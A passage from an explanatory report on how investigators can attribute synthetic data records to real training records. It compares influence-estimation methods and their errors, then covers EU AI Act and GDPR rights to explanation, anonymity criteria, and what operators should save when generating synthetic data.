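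The researchers then kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They compared three influence methods with BM25 text search on a sample of about 5 million training sentences. They ranked the training sentences by the difference in their influence on a correct and an incorrect version of each test sentence. The table shows how many of the top ten had the removed property, for the models trained on the largest corpora.

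| Property | Example | Best influence method | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
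| Facts, general corpus | Two linked names | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Two linked names | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was the best for facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

The comparison on facts puts text search at a disadvantage. For example, contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". Text search did much better when it used only the true sentence. The influence methods worked nearly as well with the correct sentence alone as with the contrast for facts, questions and "there", but not for reflexives or words that need a negative.

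Many of the top-ranked sentences without the property had a related feature, as "the boy hurt his knee" does for reflexives. These may have helped the model learn the pattern, so they weren't necessarily mistakes. For facts from Wikipedia, 19% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to dividing gradients by their length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence.

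A similar list for the Marlbeck row might contain neighbours with other diagnoses and Addison's patients from other towns. Some could have contributed, but the list alone wouldn't show which. The study also used only one training seed per model, so another run might have produced different percentages.

### Errors in methods that follow training

Methods such as TracIn and SOURCE estimate a training record's effect by following the steps of training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods' errors into three kinds. The formula may describe a different training procedure from the one the operator used, it may treat nonlinear effects as linear, or the computer may round numbers differently from run to run. The rounding error was small in the paper's tests.

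The largest mismatch in the procedure was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed learning rate. Modern models mostly use AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and rescales the step for each weight. To measure the resulting error, Deng and colleagues removed a record from a single training step, repeated the rest of training unchanged, and compared the effect with the predictions. The table shows the rank correlations.

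| Model | Highest learning rate, plain formula | Highest learning rate, AdamW formula | Lowest learning rate, plain formula | Lowest learning rate, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

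The right formula always helped, but a high learning rate could still ruin the estimate. A long stretch of training after the model used the record could also ruin it, because small errors build up at every later step. A patient's record used only early in training would therefore get a less reliable score than one used near the end. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each record's error without retraining. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an investigator could use them to flag scores that are likely to be unreliable.

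### When methods disagree

Checking whether several methods agree takes less compute than retraining. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods, and their results show how much agreement to expect. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate embedding model (which turns texts into lists of numbers) or shared words. They used each method to score 1,000 random documents for every combination of model and task.

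A rule used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would select. It was consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only between shared words and embeddings.

Even within a family, methods could produce very different complete rankings. Plain gradient methods and a version adjusted for curvature predicted each other well, yet their full rankings had almost no correlation on average. One possible reason is that the prediction rule adapts to each output and can reverse an order, so two methods with opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly. For an investigator, such a reversal would swap the records that supported the synthetic row with those that made it less probable.

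Two gradient methods that select the same patient may share an error. Agreement between a gradient method and a text search is better evidence that the patient is relevant, but it doesn't replace retraining.

### Choosing the method that gives the wanted answer

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. If each of the twelve methods had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a particular patient's record as influential, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would flag it 46% of the time. If each family behaved like a single method, the figure would be 19%. A claimant who ran all twelve and reported only one could easily mislead a court.

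A hospital that wanted to deny responsibility could do the opposite. Damping shrinks the estimated effects of rare records, so increasing it could make a unique patient's record look harmless without any change of method. The amount of stored data also matters. On the same GPT-2 model, *LoRIF*'s score on the LDS rose from 0.14 to 0.34 as its stored data grew from 4 to 511 gigabytes. The analyst can also choose the target quantity and the near-copy used for an influence contrast.

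The best protection is to choose the method and its settings by how well they find planted causes, and to write them down before anyone scores the disputed record. The final account should include every method the investigator ran, including those that found nothing, with enough detail for the other side to repeat the work.

### A checklist

- **Any explanation.** Fix the record, target quantity, method and control before looking at the results.
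- **Fields that look artificial.** Train a second detector on different rows, and check that it gives the same fields.
- **Training records.** Retrain without the named records and, separately, without equally similar ones that scored low. Use several seeds and report the spread. If nothing changes, remove records that might carry the same information as well.
- **Words or examples in a prompt.** Repeat the successful edits with fresh runs. Make an irrelevant edit of the same size to see how much any edit changes the output.
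- **A reason the model gives.** Change only the detail it cites, and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
- **A replayed record.** Replay it first with nothing changed, and stop if the result differs from the original. If the sampler is unknown, try more than one. If nobody saved the noise, infer it many times and report how often the answer changes.

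## Giving explanations in health care, finance and official statistics

Which method to use depends on who is asking about the record. A woman who thinks the Marlbeck row describes her wants to know whether the hospital used her file, while a researcher reading the same row wants to know whether such patients exist and doesn't need to know whose file was used.

### Who asks, and what they can learn

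| Who asks | Question | Method | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who recognises herself | Did this row depend on my record? | Look for her in the list of training records, then retrain without her | Strong for a one-of-a-kind value, otherwise a probability |
| A researcher with a rare case | Do such cases exist? | Ask the data holder to count them in the real records | Conclusive for those records, but they may be an incomplete sample |
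| A bank with a model trained on synthetic loans | Did the model learn something false? | Compare synthetic loans with real holdout loans | Strong for large groups, weak for a single loan |
| A regulator | Did the release expose people? | Holdout test | A known false-alarm rate, but a pass doesn't prove safety |

In tests by Yao and colleagues, CTGAN never produced the native country "Holland-Netherlands" when the one US census record containing it was left out of the training data. If the person behind that record saw the value in a synthetic file and asked why, the data holder could give an unusually clear answer, that their record was almost certainly the reason.

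Most matches are harder to judge. Liu, Soni and Nguyen had language models rewrite hospital notes, and the rewritten notes sometimes contained names that weren't in the originals. A patient who finds their own name in such a note may therefore be seeing a coincidence. Amin and colleagues consider a hospital that fine-tunes an open language model on patient files. The model may have already learned a patient's name from the web, so the hospital needs to know how much fine-tuning increased the risk of the model producing that name. Counting how often the name appears in the model's output before and after fine-tuning gives a rough answer. To isolate the effect of one patient's record, the hospital would have to repeat the fine-tuning without that record.

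The type of generator matters a great deal when the researcher is judging whether an unfamiliar pair of values is real. At the rates that Escudié and colleagues found in German cancer data, two fields in a file of 100,000 records would hold an average of 4,000 invented pairs with PGM and 10 with PrivSyn. Suppose each file also holds 10 pairs that are real but rare. An unfamiliar pair is then 400 times as likely to be invented as real in the PGM file, and equally likely to be either in the PrivSyn file.

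A bank can look for faults in whole regions of its data. Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Scalable Visualisation and Explainability of Synthetic Datasets* describes a tool for this and tries it on insurance records. The team took 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic customers, placed similar ones close together on a map, and divided the map into cells. In each cell, the tool tested whether real or synthetic customers were more common than chance would explain. It flagged seven regions, including one where synthetic customers with extreme insurance charges greatly outnumbered real ones.

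The team had planted unrealistic charges and numbers of children in the synthetic data, so this shows that the tool works but doesn't show that the generator was faulty. Other cells contained mostly real customers, whom the generator had apparently failed to imitate. Finding such gaps would be more useful to an insurer, although the planted values may have caused some of them by moving synthetic customers elsewhere on the map.

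A tool that tests each cell for an imbalance between real and synthetic records can't flag a single strange loan. If the two kinds are equally common overall, five records in a cell would be all real or all synthetic 6.25% of the time by chance. A cell therefore needs at least six records to pass the usual 5% threshold, and more once the tool corrects for testing many cells.

The bank also has to check what its model learned. Suppose a credit model trained on synthetic loans predicts that 12% of self-employed applicants under 30 will default, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Among 400 such borrowers in the real holdout loans, 24 defaulted, which is 6% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The model has probably learned a pattern that the generator exaggerated. The bank can look for the synthetic loans responsible by scoring them for influence on the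 credit model, removing the top-ranked ones and retraining. This reveals nothing about real customers that the synthetic file doesn't already reveal. The bank needs the generator's training records only if it also wants to know why the generator exaggerated the pattern.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation if three conditions hold.

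1. An organisation made a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. The system must be in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, but not in the part of that list on critical infrastructure.
2. The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
3. They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. DATUREX's *Recital 171*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, states that the right covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output and that the explanation should help people exercise their rights.

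A synthetic record isn't a decision about anyone, so the woman from Marlbeck can't use Article 86 to ask where the record came from. An applicant refused a loan by a model trained on synthetic loans has a stronger claim to an explanation, because Annex III includes credit scoring. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, medical devices fall under the Act's other list, Annex I. A patient therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the system is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

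It is unclear how much the bank has to tell the applicant about the synthetic loans. Goethals and colleagues suggest that explaining the system's role presumably includes explaining why it produced that output for that person. The article doesn't mention training data, and the duty falls on the organisation that used the system, which may have bought the model without the data. An explanation such as "a smaller loan would have been approved" therefore seems to fit the wording. But if the bank knows that the refusal rests on a default rate that its generator exaggerated, an explanation that leaves this out would deprive the applicant of the best argument against the decision, and it is hard to see how it could be "meaningful".

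### When the right applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. These dates come from the new timetable in the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, except for provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video, for generators already on the market before August |
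| 2 December 2027 | Classification and requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk systems under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus left it unchanged and *Article 113*, which sets the Act's application dates, gives it no separate date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Act applies to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, except for its bans on certain practices and its 2030 deadline for public authorities.

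Together, these provisions suggest that a bank with an existing credit model owes applicants no explanation under Article 86 today, and may never owe one if the model's design stays the same. The opposite reading is also possible, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new synthetic loans would count as a significant change in design.

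Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions, so an applicant refused without human involvement can rely on it now.

Synthetic clinical notes clearly fall under the duty to mark artificial content, since they are text. It is less certain whether the duty covers tables. A mark shows that a record is artificial, but not which real records influenced it.

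### Duties about the data behind a model

Companies that develop high-risk systems will also have to account for their training data. *Article 10 Data and data governance*, RGPD's copy of the amended text, requires their practices to cover design choices, how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes a further requirement that datasets be relevant and "sufficiently representative".

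A sensible account of where synthetic loans came from would include the generator and the real loans it was trained on. A detector can help check whether the synthetic loans are representative by showing which kinds of borrower are too rare or too common. A bank that buys a generator may need the vendor's help with both. The Act will require a developer and its suppliers of tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. It is debatable whether this covers a company that sells only a finished synthetic file.

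The Omnibus also gives developers a reason to document the weaknesses of synthetic data. A new Article 4a allows them to use sensitive data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias, but only if using other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, and they must record why. If a detector shows that a generator produces too few patients from a minority group, that would be good evidence that its synthetic data is inadequate for this purpose.

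Makers of medical devices also don't yet know how fully the AI Act will apply to them. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including those on data. Research has a broader exemption, because the Act doesn't cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or their output, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital's research generator may therefore qualify, but a commercial diagnostic system later trained on the records it generates would not.

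### When synthetic data count as personal data

Data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, and a synthetic file isn't exempt just because a program generated it. *Toward Practical Anonymity* (Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published by the engineering association IEEE, found no universal threshold for calling such a file anonymous. It recommends three criteria from a former group of EU data-protection regulators, which can be applied to the Marlbeck row.

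- *Singling out* means isolating the records that identify a person. The town and diagnosis together point to one real woman.
- *Linkability* means connecting two or more records about the same person or group. A reader might connect the row with a local news story about her illness.
- *Inference* means deducing one detail from others with significant probability. A neighbour who knows the woman's age and town could guess her diagnosis correctly, but would get her income wrong by £5,583.

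The criteria are hard to apply to phantom matches, because a neighbour may believe that a synthetic row describes a particular woman even if the generator never used her record. A holdout test can help a hospital show that its generator didn't leak her data, but it can't show that the row is harmless to her.

Boudewijn and colleagues report that the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, considers the purpose and setting of the processing, and accepts that a secure research environment may reduce the risk of an attack. The same file could therefore be safe enough to share with approved researchers but not to publish online. Boudewijn and colleagues suggest that organisations may have to repeat parts of the risk assessment for every new synthetic file, because the input data, settings and intended use can change. They add that a trained generator may itself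 be personal data if someone could extract records from it.

These rules may also change. In June 2026, representatives of the member states were still considering a separate law to amend the GDPR, according to a note from the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### Explaining a record without exposing someone

Naming the training record behind a synthetic one discloses a real person's data. If a statistics office explains that the value "Holland-Netherlands" in a synthetic record came from its only Dutch-born respondent, anyone who knows that respondent learns that their record is in the training data. Refusing to answer can disclose the same thing if the office refuses only when the synthetic record came from a real one.

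Influence scores can also leak information about the training data. Suppose a hospital's website returned the highest influence score for any row a visitor submitted. A visitor could describe a neighbour, vary the diagnosis and see which version scored highest. The website could then be used for membership inference, which means working out whether someone's record was in the training data. It could also change the legal status of a released file, because whether people are identifiable depends partly on what other information is available to those who hold the file.

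One solution is to give the full explanation only to an auditor, who sees the names and publishes a conclusion. The amended Act similarly lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems and explain them, and lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the national authorities. The drawback is that the person who asked for the explanation has to trust the auditor. A hospital can tell a patient about her own record once it has checked her identity, but it shouldn't show her a ranking that includes other patients.

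Group-level answers are easier to publish. A hospital could report that at least 45% of a file's matches with training records would not have occurred without those records, and it need not identify any of them. But several harmless answers can together reveal something about one person. Suppose the hospital publishes a total of −3.9 for the estimated removal effects on the Marlbeck row of all its patients with Addison's disease, then publishes −2.5 for those outside Marlbeck. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −1.4, the effect of the record of the one woman in Marlbeck with the disease. Choosing the groups in advance and setting a minimum group size reduces this risk.

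The hospital can also add noise to its answers. If one patient can change a count by at most one, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 makes that answer differentially private with an epsilon of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which hardly affects a count of 116 but hides whether a count is 0 or 1. Each further answer weakens the protection, so the hospital has to limit how many it gives.

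The group-level tool from Leeds needs the same care because it lets users download the data points in a flagged region, which can include real customers. The maps could be suitable for publication after a check for small groups, but the downloads should stay inside the company.

A privacy guarantee can sometimes replace an explanation. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 would have ruled out the fourfold increase in the Marlbeck example, and an epsilon of 0.1 would leave little for an explanation to attribute to any one person. However, such strong protection makes it hard for the generator to learn a real pattern from one or two patients, which is a serious loss for rare-disease researchers. Amin and colleagues warn that organisations often choose an epsilon so large that the formal guarantee means almost nothing, though they note that many users of such systems, most famously the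 US Census, argue that the privacy benefits are still real.

A strong guarantee is probably best for a public census file, because the office can't control who receives the file or investigate every resemblance. A hospital that shares rare cases with a few approved researchers has more reason to accept a weaker guarantee and rely on an auditor. Both organisations should publish group-level results, since outsiders otherwise have no evidence to judge.

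### What to save when generating data

Most of these answers depend on material that the operator must save when it trains the generator or produces the file.

| Item to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, weights and software | The record's probability, where the model provides one, and influence scores if the training records also survive |
| Prompt, conditions, schema and example records | Tests of which words, settings or examples mattered |
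| Seed, sampler type and sampler state | Replay of the same draw with one field changed |
| List of training records and a secure copy of them | Retraining without a named record |
| Starting weights, data order and training settings | A retrained model that differs only in the removed record, as far as possible |
| Holdout records and the random rule that selected them | An estimate of how many matches are phantoms |
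| Filters, with counts of the rows they rejected | Separating the generator's behaviour from later selection |
| Privacy settings, including epsilon | A limit on how much any one record could have mattered |

The earliest decision is which records to hold out of training. Once a hospital has trained a generator on every patient, it can't create a fair control group for that generator, even from new patients. It would have to train another generator on a random part of the data, and that generator might behave differently.

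Filters are easy to forget because they run after the generator. Suppose a generator assigns Addison's disease to 2 in 10,000 synthetic patients, and a filter keeps every record with a rare diagnosis but only a tenth of the others. About 20 in 10,000 released records will then show the disease. An investigator who didn't know about the filter could waste weeks looking for the cause in the training data.

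The training records contain personal data, and the model's weights may as well, so the operator needs a legal basis for keeping them, restricted access and a deletion date. Keeping the training records can defeat a common purpose of synthetic data. Boudewijn and colleagues list long-term retention among its uses, with an organisation keeping the synthetic version after it has to delete the real records. Once the real records are gone, nobody can retrain the model with one of them left out or check whether a new match is a phantom.

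An organisation that has to delete its real data should run the holdout test and any planned retraining first. It can keep the group-level results if they don't identify anyone. If a vendor runs the generator, the contract should specify what the vendor must save, for how long, and who can inspect it. Otherwise, the vendor may have already deleted the model by the time someone recognises herself in a synthetic record and the hospital asks about it.
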